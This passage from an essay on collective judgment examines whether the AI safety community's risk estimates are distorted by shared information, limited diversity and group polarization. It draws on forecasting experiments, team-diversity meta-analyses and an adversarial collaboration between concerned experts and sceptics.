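Whether people have the same information also matters, and it may not be possible to tell this from their forecasts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give an example with a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. An observer should put the chance that the coin has two heads at 2/3. If two observers saw the same flip, their joint answer should also be 2/3, but if they saw different flips of the same coin, both heads, it should be 4/5. Each observer reports 2/3 in either case, so nobody could tell from their reports which joint answer is right.

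For the same reason, the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. This adjustment makes sense if forecasters who reach similar answers have partly different evidence. If they had all read the same article, it would make the combined forecast overconfident.

The project's teams also had a safeguard that many close-knit communities lack. In Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, Mellers points out that members could discuss their reasons but still submit their forecasts anonymously. Members could therefore disagree with the team without having to say so openly.

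Training and teamwork can move many people in the same wrong direction at once. In one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened before, and lowered their estimates as the months passed without incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on this question, scoring 1.44, than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31. A single surprise doesn't show that the teams' method was bad, since unlikely events should sometimes happen.

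### Selection needs a record

All these methods rely on scored questions that resemble the one at issue. Fantasy football players make the same kind of choice every week, and economists forecast the same indicators every quarter. In *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, Huang, Broomell and Golman state that weighting people by their records requires their accuracy to be known and to stay the same over time.

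Forecasting skill may not carry over even to a closely related subject. Budescu and Chen compared how well the same economists had forecast inflation and growth in Europe. For 41% of them, the contribution to the group's accuracy was positive on one and negative on the other. If the two skills were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%. Choosing the best forecasters is also of little use when none of them knows much. On growth, neither the plain average nor the weighted one beat a forecast that treated every outcome as equally likely.

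The Good Judgment Project's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year. A question about catastrophe by 2100 has more than 250 times that average left to run, and nobody has ever been scored on one like it. Researchers can score people on short-range questions about AI, but assuming that skill at predicting next year's test results carries over to predicting human extinction is a much bigger leap than assuming that skill at forecasting inflation carries over to growth.

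Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert panels' answers with the outcomes and found that agreement among the experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Yet without scores, people may treat agreement as a sign of skill. In an experiment that Soll describes, participants who saw only the predictions of four business consultants put more trust in panels whose answers were close together, while those who saw only the consultants' fields of expertise preferred a varied panel.

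The AI safety community has mostly had to choose its members without such scores. Fellowships and employers judge applicants' work, and the AI Alignment Forum admits people who have won the trust of existing members. These methods may well find able people, but they also favour those whose reasoning existing members find convincing. They therefore probably raise r, and nobody can check how much they raise v on the questions that matter most.

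## Which kinds of diversity improve accuracy

A community that has no scores for choosing its members could still look for people who differ, but only some differences reduce error. Suppose ten people forecast the same quantity, and each person's error has a variance of 1. Mistakes that everyone makes account for 0.3 of it, weaknesses of the method they all use for 0.5, and personal slips for 0.2. Averaging the ten forecasts reduces only the personal part, from 0.2 to 0.02, so the error of the average has a variance of 0.82. If five of them switch to an equally good method with unrelated weaknesses, the part due to method falls to 0.25 and the total to 0.57. If the ten instead come from ten different countries but all use the first method, the total stays at 0.82.

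These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI risk. But researchers have spent decades measuring whether diverse teams do better work.

### Diversity and team performance

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, the largest meta-analysis on this subject. They sorted diversity into demographic, job-related (such as people's roles and how long they had held them) and cognitive. Job-related diversity is the closest of these to informational diversity. The cognitive category is a poor measure of how people think, because most of its results concerned level of education or subject of degree.

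The table compares their average correlations with those from three earlier meta-analyses: *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007), van Dijk and colleagues (2012), and Triana and colleagues (2021). The last looked only at differences in personality, values and culture.

| Year | Studies | Results | Demographic | Job-related | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
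| 2007 | 35 | 78 | not significant | 0.10 | – |
| 2012 | 146 | 612 | −0.02 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 2021 | 94 | 280 | – | – | −0.01 |
| 2024 | 615 | 2,638 | 0.014 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

All three average correlations from 2024 are statistically significant but tiny. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance to call any correlation below 0.1 insubstantial, and all three were clearly below that. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team with more job-related diversity than the median team has a 51.3% chance of performing above the median. For demographic diversity, the chance is 50.4%.

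Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations between diversity and team performance lie between about −0.17 and 0.22, so diverse teams do noticeably better in some settings and noticeably worse in others, and it is hard to predict which. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams. Correlations were also slightly more positive on complex tasks for job-related and cognitive diversity, but not for demographic diversity. AI safety research is complex, so it is probably one of the more favourable settings, but even in those the average correlations are below 0.1.

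Job-related diversity looks more useful than demographic diversity in the table, but part of that difference may come from how researchers measured performance. Many studies asked supervisors or team members to rate the team, and a supervisor with a low opinion of some group may underrate teams that include its members. Van Dijk and colleagues found a negative correlation between demographic diversity and performance (−0.05) when people rated performance, but no significant correlation when the measure was objective, such as earnings or patents. When Wallrich and colleagues kept only objective measures, demographic and job-related diversity had the same correlation with performance, 0.025.

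Some of the estimates may also be too high. Significant negative results for demographic diversity were much less likely to be published than significant positive ones. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the expected negative results appeared. Articles that set out to test the effect of diversity also reported stronger correlations than articles that included it as a background variable.

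The main difficulty in applying this research to judgments about AI is that it mostly measures team performance rather than accuracy. Nearly half of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis concerned management teams, mostly at the top of a company, and one common measure was the company's financial performance. Directors can forecast demand correctly and still lose money because a factory burns down. Few of the studies compared a judgment with the truth, so diversity could affect accuracy more than these correlations suggest, or not at all.

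### Demographic diversity

Many researchers say demographic diversity can both help and harm a group. People from different backgrounds may know different things, but they may also trust one another less and communicate badly. There is some evidence for these harms. Triana and colleagues found that teams whose members differed in personality, values or culture had somewhat more conflict (a correlation of 0.14). In 2024, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, or sorting colleagues into "us" and "them".

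However, Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2019), in *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity*, point out that demographic diversity could improve a group's judgment even when no member has special knowledge. People who see that their colleagues differ from them may expect different opinions and so prepare more carefully. They may also feel less need to agree with someone unlike themselves. In a uniform group, a member might assume that a colleague has the same information she does, only skim a document, and so never notice that it contradicts what the colleague says.

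The best-known experiment on this idea, in *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues, 2014), measured accuracy in small trading markets in Southeast Asia and North America. According to Pacific Standard's *Ethnic Diversity Deflates Market Bubbles*, 180 people with backgrounds in business or finance traded a dividend-paying stock for ten rounds in groups of six. Half the groups were ethnically uniform, and the others had at least one member of a minority, for example one Malay trader among five Chinese. The traders knew the make-up of their group but could not talk, and they traded anonymously.

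Prices matched the stock's true value 58% better in the mixed markets. Traders in the uniform markets overpaid more, and *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* reports that their errors were more correlated. The correlation matters most here because averaging can't remove correlated errors. The philosophy article *Hidden figures* notes that even people who were good at pricing tended to make mistakes in the uniform markets.

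Evan Apfelbaum, one of the experimenters, says in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the main effect was a loss of accuracy in the ethnically uniform markets, not a gain in the mixed ones. A plausible explanation is that traders in uniform groups assumed that anyone offering a high price had good reasons. The traders couldn't speak to each other, so the mixed groups can't have done better by sharing knowledge from different backgrounds.

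The experiment's 180 people, in groups of six, made only 30 markets, and each market counts as roughly one observation because its traders affect one another's prices. A figure like 58% therefore needs replication before anyone relies on it. The experiment also studied price bubbles, where copying others is a mistake. If some traders had known much more than the rest, trusting their prices would have been sensible, and a group with less trust might have done worse.

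### When distrust helps a group

In *Landscapes and Bandits*, the philosopher Alice Huang (2023) used two existing models to build a simulation that includes both demographic diversity and what she calls functional diversity, meaning differences in how people solve problems.

One model was the ring of 2,000 points that Grim and colleagues had used to compare random teams with teams of the best solvers. In the other, by Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel, people repeatedly choose between a coin that lands heads 50% of the time and one that does so 50.1% of the time, much as doctors might choose between two treatments that are almost equally good. If everyone fully trusts everyone else's results, the whole group can settle on the worse coin after a lucky run, and then nobody collects the evidence that would show the mistake. Fazelpour and Steel found that, under certain conditions, groups chose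 better if their members gave less weight to results from people outside their own subgroup.

In Huang's model, nine searchers explore the ring, and each reading they take of a point's value is off by a random amount. If someone a searcher trusts has already visited a point, she accepts that person's reading. Otherwise she takes a new one, and the group uses the average of all its readings. If each reading has a standard deviation of 8, the average of four people's readings has a standard deviation of 4.

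Distrust makes people check each other's work. This helped most in teams of the best solvers, whose similar methods often led them to the same points. Functionally diverse teams gained less because their members seldom visited the same point. Under full trust, the diverse teams beat the expert teams by a wide margin, but the gap narrowed somewhat as distrust increased. Distrust also led to more exploration, since two people with different readings of the same point could move on to different points.

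If Huang's result carries over to real groups, critics of the AI safety community have a better argument for demographic diversity than they usually give. A group whose members all think alike would gain most from members who don't automatically believe each other.

Huang's model leaves out the harms of distrust, such as poor communication, so distrust could never make a group worse off overall. It also represents demographic diversity only as distrust between subgroups. Huang acknowledges that whether people trust those of their own background more is an empirical question, and that this may vary from case to case. In her model, the readings improve because people repeat them. An AI safety laboratory could get that benefit by having a second team rerun important experiments, even if both teams had the same background and trusted each other completely.

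### Informational diversity

Informational diversity improves accuracy more directly. Besides keeping a mistake in one source from misleading everyone, it lets people pool what they know and reach a conclusion that none of them could have reached alone. Steel and colleagues give the example of a team improving software that reads websites aloud. A member with a visual impairment knows of a fault that the others have never encountered, and a programmer knows how to redesign the software to remove it. The team can fix the fault only if the member who knows of it mentions it and the programmer takes it seriously.

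Steel and colleagues describe a study by Alina Lungeanu and Noshir Contractor of research teams in oncofertility, a new field that aims to preserve the fertility of cancer patients. Teams with more varied knowledge published more. Gender diversity made no difference, and international teams published less, perhaps because they found it harder to coordinate. Van Dijk and colleagues found a similar pattern in objective measures of performance on highly complex tasks and tasks that required innovation. Task-related diversity was associated with better performance, but demographic diversity was not.

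Publishing more papers doesn't mean being right more often, so this evidence is still indirect. The effects are also small, given how useful this diversity seems. One likely reason is that the studies used job titles, which are easy to record but a crude measure of what people know. A finance director and a marketing director may read the same reports, while two engineers with the same title may have worked on different machines.

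### Methodological diversity

Methodological diversity may be the kind that matters most for AI risk, but it has even less direct evidence behind it. Two methods can fail for unrelated reasons even when the people using them have read the same books. For example, a forecast from base rates, such as counts of past disasters, can be wrong because AI is unlike earlier technologies, while a conceptual argument can be wrong because one of its steps is false.

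Adding a second method can improve a group's accuracy even if that method is less accurate than the first. Let a and b be the variances of the errors that come from the first and second methods, and suppose these errors are unrelated. If half the group uses each method, the methods contribute (a + b)/4 to the variance of the group's average. This is less than a, the contribution if everyone used the first method, whenever b is less than 3a. In the opening example, where a is 0.5, the group would gain from adding any method with a variance below 1.5. A method with a higher variance would make the average less accurate unless it got less than half the weight.

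A different way of judging quality differs from a different method of estimation, as a recent simulation helps to show. *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) models scientists who have the same evidence but legitimately different aims. The paper uses photosynthesis research as an example. The chemist Justus von Liebig proposed a model in 1843 to improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed one in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later researchers with other aims borrowed parts of earlier models like these.

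In the standard version of the simulation, 30 scientists each hold an approach made up of ten yes-or-no choices. In each round a scientist changes one choice at random, keeps the change if she likes the result better, and then looks at what her colleagues have found. How much she likes a choice depends on five of the other choices, so she can easily get stuck with an approach that no single change would improve. A coefficient d sets how often the scientists disagree about the value of a choice, from 0, where they all have the same standards, to 1, where they disagree about everything. A community's success is the average score its members give their own final approaches.

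Michelini and Osorio found that communities with diverse standards (a d of about 0.3 or more) could do better than uniform ones. Scientists with the same standards tend to get stuck in the same place, while those with different standards keep exploring. The advantage appeared only if all the scientists talked to each other and shared even the approaches they had rejected, because an idea that is useless to one scientist may be what another needs. Even then, the diverse communities were behind for roughly the first 30 or 40 of 150 rounds.

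Michelini and Osorio then changed the measure of success. They picked one scientist at random, treated her standards as the only correct ones, and scored everyone by them. By this measure, diverse communities never did better than uniform ones, and the more diverse they were, the worse they did.

Both results are relevant to AI safety. Some researchers want to make current systems reliable, while others want safeguards that would still work on far more capable ones. If both aims are legitimate, the first result suggests that the two groups should work closely and publish their failures, since a technique one group abandons may suit the other. But a question such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 has only one right answer, regardless of people's values, so the first result gives no reason to expect that people with different values will estimate the probability more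 accurately.

The second result is not an argument against mixing methods of estimation. Where the simulated scientists disagree, their scores are independent random numbers, so a wrong standard contains no information about the correct one. But base rates and conceptual arguments may both contain some information about the risk from AI, and if they do, a group can gain by combining them.

### Which differences matter in AI safety

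No experiment has separated the effects of these kinds of diversity by comparing AI risk forecasts from differently composed groups, so we can only infer how the research applies to the AI safety community. It helps to divide a risk estimate into its parts. Suppose a group puts the chance that someone builds extremely capable AI this century at 80%, the chance that such a system would pursue harmful goals at 50%, and the chance that nobody could stop it at 50%. Multiplying the three gives a 20% chance of catastrophe.

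A computer security specialist may have no special knowledge of the first two numbers, but she has experience of how safeguards hold up against a capable opponent. The total falls to 10% if she persuades the group to lower the third number to 25%, and rises to 30% if she persuades it to raise that number to 75%. One person with relevant experience can correct a large shared error even if she accepts everything else the group believes.

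Other disciplines can inform other parts of the estimate. Machine-learning researchers know how training works and where it has fallen short, which matters for judging whether present methods can produce human-level AI. Economists know how long companies take to adopt new technologies and what slows them down, which matters for the forecast dates. Philosophers can check whether an argument about goal-directed machines depends on an undefended premise. Expertise in security and machine learning may be especially useful, because the safety researchers in Field's survey disagreed with other experts about switching AI off and about what present methods can achieve.

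However, a degree in one of these subjects doesn't guarantee that someone will reduce the community's shared error. An economist who takes her view of dangerous goals from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reduces that error only on questions where she has evidence of her own, such as AI timelines.

Differences in nationality, sex, age and university improve accuracy mainly when they give people different knowledge. A researcher in Beijing who reads Chinese technical papers and knows how laboratories there test their models has information that most people in Berkeley lack, but a researcher from Beijing who learned the subject from the usual reading list on a fellowship in Cambridge may not. Older people may remember why confident predictions failed during an earlier generation of AI, but only if they worked in the field or followed it closely at the time.

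### Demographic difference as a proxy

Demographic differences are much easier to see than differences in information and method, but they are not always a good proxy for them. The proxy works best when people's backgrounds have given them experience that bears on the question, as with the visually impaired member of the software team. Recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds may also help when a hiring committee doesn't know what knowledge it is missing. If its members all learned the subject from the same books, they may not think of interview questions that would reveal an unfamiliar kind of knowledge, but wider recruiting might bring some of it in by chance.

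For most purposes, belonging to an underrepresented group is a weak proxy for how someone reasons. Suppose that 20% of all applicants to an AI safety organisation reason mainly from base rates, and that 30% of the applicants from some underrepresented group do. Choosing at random from that group raises the chance of hiring one from 20% to 30%. Giving every applicant a forecasting problem and asking them to explain their reasoning would identify most of those who reason this way. An organisation can also ask applicants what they have read, where they have worked and what first persuaded them that AI was dangerous, or that it wasn't.

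Selection makes nationality an even weaker proxy for differences in views. Even if people of different nationalities hold quite different views about AI on average, those who apply for an AI safety fellowship and get in may not.

The trading experiment supports a different argument. The mere presence of other ethnic groups seemed to make people more careful, regardless of what anyone knew, so selecting people by what they have read would not provide the same benefit. But the traders were strangers who couldn't speak to each other, whereas two AI safety researchers who share an office and friends may regard each other as insiders whatever their ethnic background. It is unknown whether demographic diversity would make them check each other's reasoning more carefully.

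Steel and colleagues also warn that if demographic diversity improves judgment because people are slower to believe those unlike themselves, the benefit may depend on an injustice. Colleagues who check a newcomer's results more carefully because of her ethnicity may catch some errors, but they may also dismiss a correct warning from her that they would have believed from someone else. Wallrich and colleagues note that the moral and legal case for equal opportunities does not depend on whether diverse teams perform better. An AI safety organisation can therefore have good reasons to recruit more widely even if this does not change the accuracy of its forecasts.

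## What discussion among like-minded people does to their judgments

An AI safety organisation that recruits people with different knowledge and methods may lose some of that variety once they start talking to one another. Discussion can also push a group that already leans one way further in that direction, an effect psychologists call group polarization. If this happens among AI safety researchers, a moderately worried group could become very worried even if nothing about AI has changed.

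### From risky choices to Colorado

Psychologists came across the effect while studying risk. In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave people a set of dilemmas, such as whether an engineer with a secure job should move to a new company that pays better but might fail. Each person privately chose the lowest chance of success that would justify the risk. They then discussed the dilemmas in small groups and agreed on an answer to each. The groups tended to accept worse odds than their members had accepted alone, on average. In later experiments, groups became more cautious on some dilemmas, usually because most members had leaned towards caution beforehand.

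In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect extends beyond risk. The French students they studied had a fairly good opinion of President de Gaulle and a fairly poor one of Americans, and discussion strengthened both opinions. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni found that polarization is likely when a subject involves people personally. Earlier experiments had found conformity instead, but they used tasks like matching lines by length, which few people care about. People who have changed careers to work on AI safety do care about it, so one would expect discussion among them to polarize their opinions.

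*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) is the study closest to the charge against the AI safety community. In it, 63 Colorado citizens met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups were from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others were from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Members also moved closer to the rest of their own group, while the gap between the two cities widened. These changes appeared even in the opinions people gave anonymously afterwards, so they were not just the result of politeness towards other members.

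Discussion doesn't always do this. The political scientist James Fishkin organises discussions in which people from different parties consider evidence on contested issues. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many of them had worried that immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and they received evidence against both beliefs during the discussions. Fishkin's groups differed from the Colorado groups in who took part and what information they received, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

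### Why like-minded groups move further

One explanation is that a group leaning towards a conclusion knows more arguments for it than against it, and discussion spreads those arguments. Suppose five people start from even odds on some claim. Each knows two arguments for it, which each double the odds, and one against it, which halves them. Alone, each person arrives at odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If all their arguments are different, then after sharing them everyone has ten for and five against, which makes the odds 32 to 1, or 97%. If they all know the same three arguments, they have nothing new to tell each other and should stay at 67%.

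Like-minded people can have good reason to hold more extreme views after a discussion. If five people each have separate evidence for the same conclusion, they should be more confident once they have shared it. But they make a mistake if they count five versions of one argument as five arguments, or if they forget that the people who know the opposing arguments didn't take part. A community whose members read the same things could easily make both mistakes.

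The other explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Someone may think of herself as more concerned about a problem than most people, learn in discussion that the others are just as concerned, and take a more extreme position to stay ahead of them. This can happen without any new arguments, so it gives her no good reason to change her view.

The psychologist Daniel Isenberg reviewed the evidence in 1986 and concluded that both processes occur, though arguments usually have the larger effect. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, cites his review as support for the view that both theories have held up over time.

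The two theories make opposite predictions about a group with two opposed camps. The camps should move apart if people mainly compare themselves with their own side, and closer together if people mainly respond to arguments, because each camp hears arguments it didn't know. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates, in which the camps moved much closer together. The groups as a whole also became more extreme in the usual way, but this shift was small by comparison. The camps converged less on popular topics, presumably because both sides had already heard most of the arguments.

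Another, simpler process is that people talk themselves into stronger views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeatedly stating an opinion made it more extreme, and the effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and used them as their own.

### When the question has a correct answer

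The polarization experiments can't show whether discussion made people less accurate, because an opinion about affirmative action can't be scored as right or wrong. Researchers have used factual questions to study whether discussion affects accuracy.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students were in groups of twelve but sat in separate cubicles. They estimated each answer five times and earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each good estimate. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates.

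When students saw other people's answers, their own estimates moved closer together, but their collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer starting from the middle of the twelve estimates had to include about one more on each side to reach it. Meanwhile, the students became more confident. Lorenz and colleagues call this a psychological trap, because people take their growing agreement as a sign of accuracy.

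Some of the students' extra confidence was justified, because they had rated their confidence in their own estimates, which had improved on average. By the diversity-prediction theorem, if the spread of estimates falls and the collective error stays the same, the average individual error must also fall, and a later reanalysis confirmed that it did. The agreement is more misleading to an outsider, who sees twelve similar answers and thinks that twelve people have confirmed each other.

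In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a more favourable result. In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) describes how 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. Some were placed in networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of contacts. They gave one estimate alone and two more after seeing the average of their contacts' answers. A control group also answered three times but saw nobody else's answers.

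| Change from first to third estimate | Equal networks | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation) | −43% | −3% |
| Average individual error | −23% | −3% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | not significant |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | not significant |

The mean improved because the people who were most accurate at the start changed their answers least. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. If all three move halfway to the average, it stays at 130. If the person who said 100 keeps that answer and the others move halfway, the estimates become 100, 130 and 145, and the average falls to 125. If only the person who said 160 doesn't move, the average rises to 135. Influence therefore helps a group when the members who change their answers least tend to be the most accurate.

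Becker and his colleagues also set up networks in which one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else. The spread of estimates fell by 42%, but the group's accuracy did not reliably improve. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose when it pulled the group away.

### Why the experiments disagree

In both experiments the spread shrank and individuals became more accurate, so the results conflict less than the papers' conclusions suggest. They differ on whether the group's average improved. Becker argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups to detect a gain of the size he found. Collective error in the Lorenz experiment did decline slightly, especially when students saw only the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the decline to a few enormous guesses, which raised the average the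 students saw and so drew their low estimates up towards the truth.

Whether discussion makes a group more accurate also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The students' first guesses at the number of Swiss murders had a mean of 838 and a median of 170, and the true figure was 198. Most students therefore guessed below the mean, and the true figure was also below it. If a student chosen at random had dominated a discussion, the mean would probably have moved toward the true figure. If the true figure had been 1,000, the same student would probably have moved the mean away from it.

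Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, give a rule of thumb for when discussion makes a group more accurate. A group with a dominant member tends to improve if more than half of its members' first estimates are on the same side of the mean as the truth, and to get worse if fewer than half are. The rule assumes that the dominant member is no more accurate than anyone else and doesn't pull the group so hard that it overshoots the truth. They argue that ordinary conversation works like a network with a dominant member, because some people talk more or argue better. Exchanging only numbers limits how much influence any one person can have, so its effect is more consistent.

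In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found that concentrated influence helped when the first estimates included a long tail of very high guesses, and that equal influence was better when they didn't. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a similar conclusion from a simpler model, calling the question of whether influence helps or harms "ill-defined" unless one specifies the group's initial accuracy and diversity.

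None of this helps much when nearly everyone starts with the same error. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, note that if a crowd is biased, sharing estimates moves individuals even closer to the biased answer. They propose looking at the people who resist influence. In the experiments reported in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, groups often made mistakes on questions that suggest a compelling but wrong answer, even though a person could work out the right one by logic.

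Nobody can calculate φ for AI risk, because nobody knows whether the truth lies above or below the mean. In the earlier example, the three forecasters answered 5%, 10% and 60%, so two of them are below the mean. A randomly chosen dominant member would therefore lower the group's estimate two times out of three, but nobody can tell whether that would improve it.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

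The most thorough study of how discussion affects AI risk judgments brought together people who disagreed. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the 22 participants. Eleven were "concerned" experts in relevant fields, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other effective altruists. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version.

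Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

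| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap therefore shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. Even this small shift overstates the effect of the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the growing attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptical group's. Concerned and sceptical forecasters had also failed to persuade each other in an earlier tournament.

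Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so ignorance of those arguments is not a convincing explanation.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about catastrophe. Most of the answers were due by 2030. In one example, a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their chances, these two figures average 25%, as they must for her current estimate to be consistent. At least half of each group had a question about as informative as this or more so. Such a question is worth at least 5–10% as much as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will occur.

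One of the cruxes expected to narrow the groups' disagreement most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would give the sceptics the real-world demonstration they wanted, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

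Most other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and observed cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects were weak cruxes, though people often argue about them.

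The groups were much closer on longer-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

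Much of the dispute about 2100 is therefore about speed. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents.

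This small study chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it doesn't test how like-minded people affect each other. It also has no comparison group that spent eight weeks without opponents. But the result differs sharply from the experiments with undergraduates, whose opposing groups moved much closer together. If people converge because they hear new arguments, 22 people who already know both sides' arguments have less reason to move. Hearing an argument again is less likely to resolve a disagreement about how much weight it deserves.

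For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers changed their minds about AI risk over time. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest surprising new evidence, not because people want to fit in. That inference is reasonable if the colleague judged independently. But if everyone is waiting for others to change their minds first, a group can hold on to an estimate that few of its members would reach alone.

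### Forums, fellowships and shared offices

Several of these processes could operate at once when AI safety researchers discuss AI risk. Their questions have true answers, as the one about Swiss murders did, but nobody reveals the answers afterwards. The researchers exchange arguments as well as numbers, as people did in Boulder.

New arguments should have the most effect in fellowships, where a group of newcomers reads the standard case for worrying about AI, usually with guidance from someone who accepts it. If the reading list includes few good objections, the participants could become more worried than the full set of arguments would justify. Experienced researchers have heard nearly all the arguments before, so further discussion should change their views less in this way. They could still become more extreme by repeating the arguments, as people who often write or speak about AI risk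 have to do.

On an online forum, a few writers may reach far more readers than everyone else, and votes show which opinions other members approve of. This resembles Becker's networks with one central person, except that readers choose whom to follow. If they choose well, the influence of these few writers could improve their estimates. In a shared office, a respected senior researcher may have similar influence over lunch. The Zurich experiment suggests that people who merely exchange their probabilities of doom would give more similar figures and become more confident in them. But after years of public discussion, prominent members of the community still give figures from about 10% to almost 100%, so any convergence is far from complete.

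An effective altruist who has talked with people in AI safety for several years describes a self-reinforcing worldview in the part of the field tied to that movement. On this account, people who feel that dangerous AI is near are the most motivated to join. They become senior, set research agendas and influence which projects get grants, and newcomers then adopt their outlook. The same person says some members assume that anyone who disagrees hasn't engaged with the arguments, reasons badly or is trying to cope with fear, but admits to relying on impressions. Someone who works on AI safety replied that the wider field is much more cautious and that many in it consider these dangers merely likely enough to deserve work.

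Most of this account concerns selection, which is different from polarization. A fellowship that admits only worried applicants will have worried graduates even if nobody changes their mind during the program. Surveying the graduates isn't enough to distinguish selection from polarization, and neither is comparing them with people who never applied.

No published study appears to have measured whether discussion among AI safety researchers shifts their risk estimates. The adversarial collaboration recorded estimates before and after, but its participants argued with people who disagreed with them. A fellowship could measure the effect by asking its members for private estimates at the start, randomly assigning half to discuss AI risk in the first month and half in the second, and asking everyone again after the first month. Giving both halves the same reading would separate the effect of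 discussion from that of the texts. The comparison would show the size of the shift, but not whether the new estimates were more accurate.

The same processes can affect sceptics. Machine-learning academics who find talk of extinction silly can spend years hearing each other say so, and a team of superforecasters may become more confident in low probabilities as members repeat that the world usually changes slowly. In the Colorado study, participants in both cities shifted their views. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration did not become more sceptical, but they had spent eight weeks arguing with people who disagreed with them, which most sceptics, like most people worried about AI, seldom do.

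## Foxes and hedgehogs: how thinking style relates to accuracy

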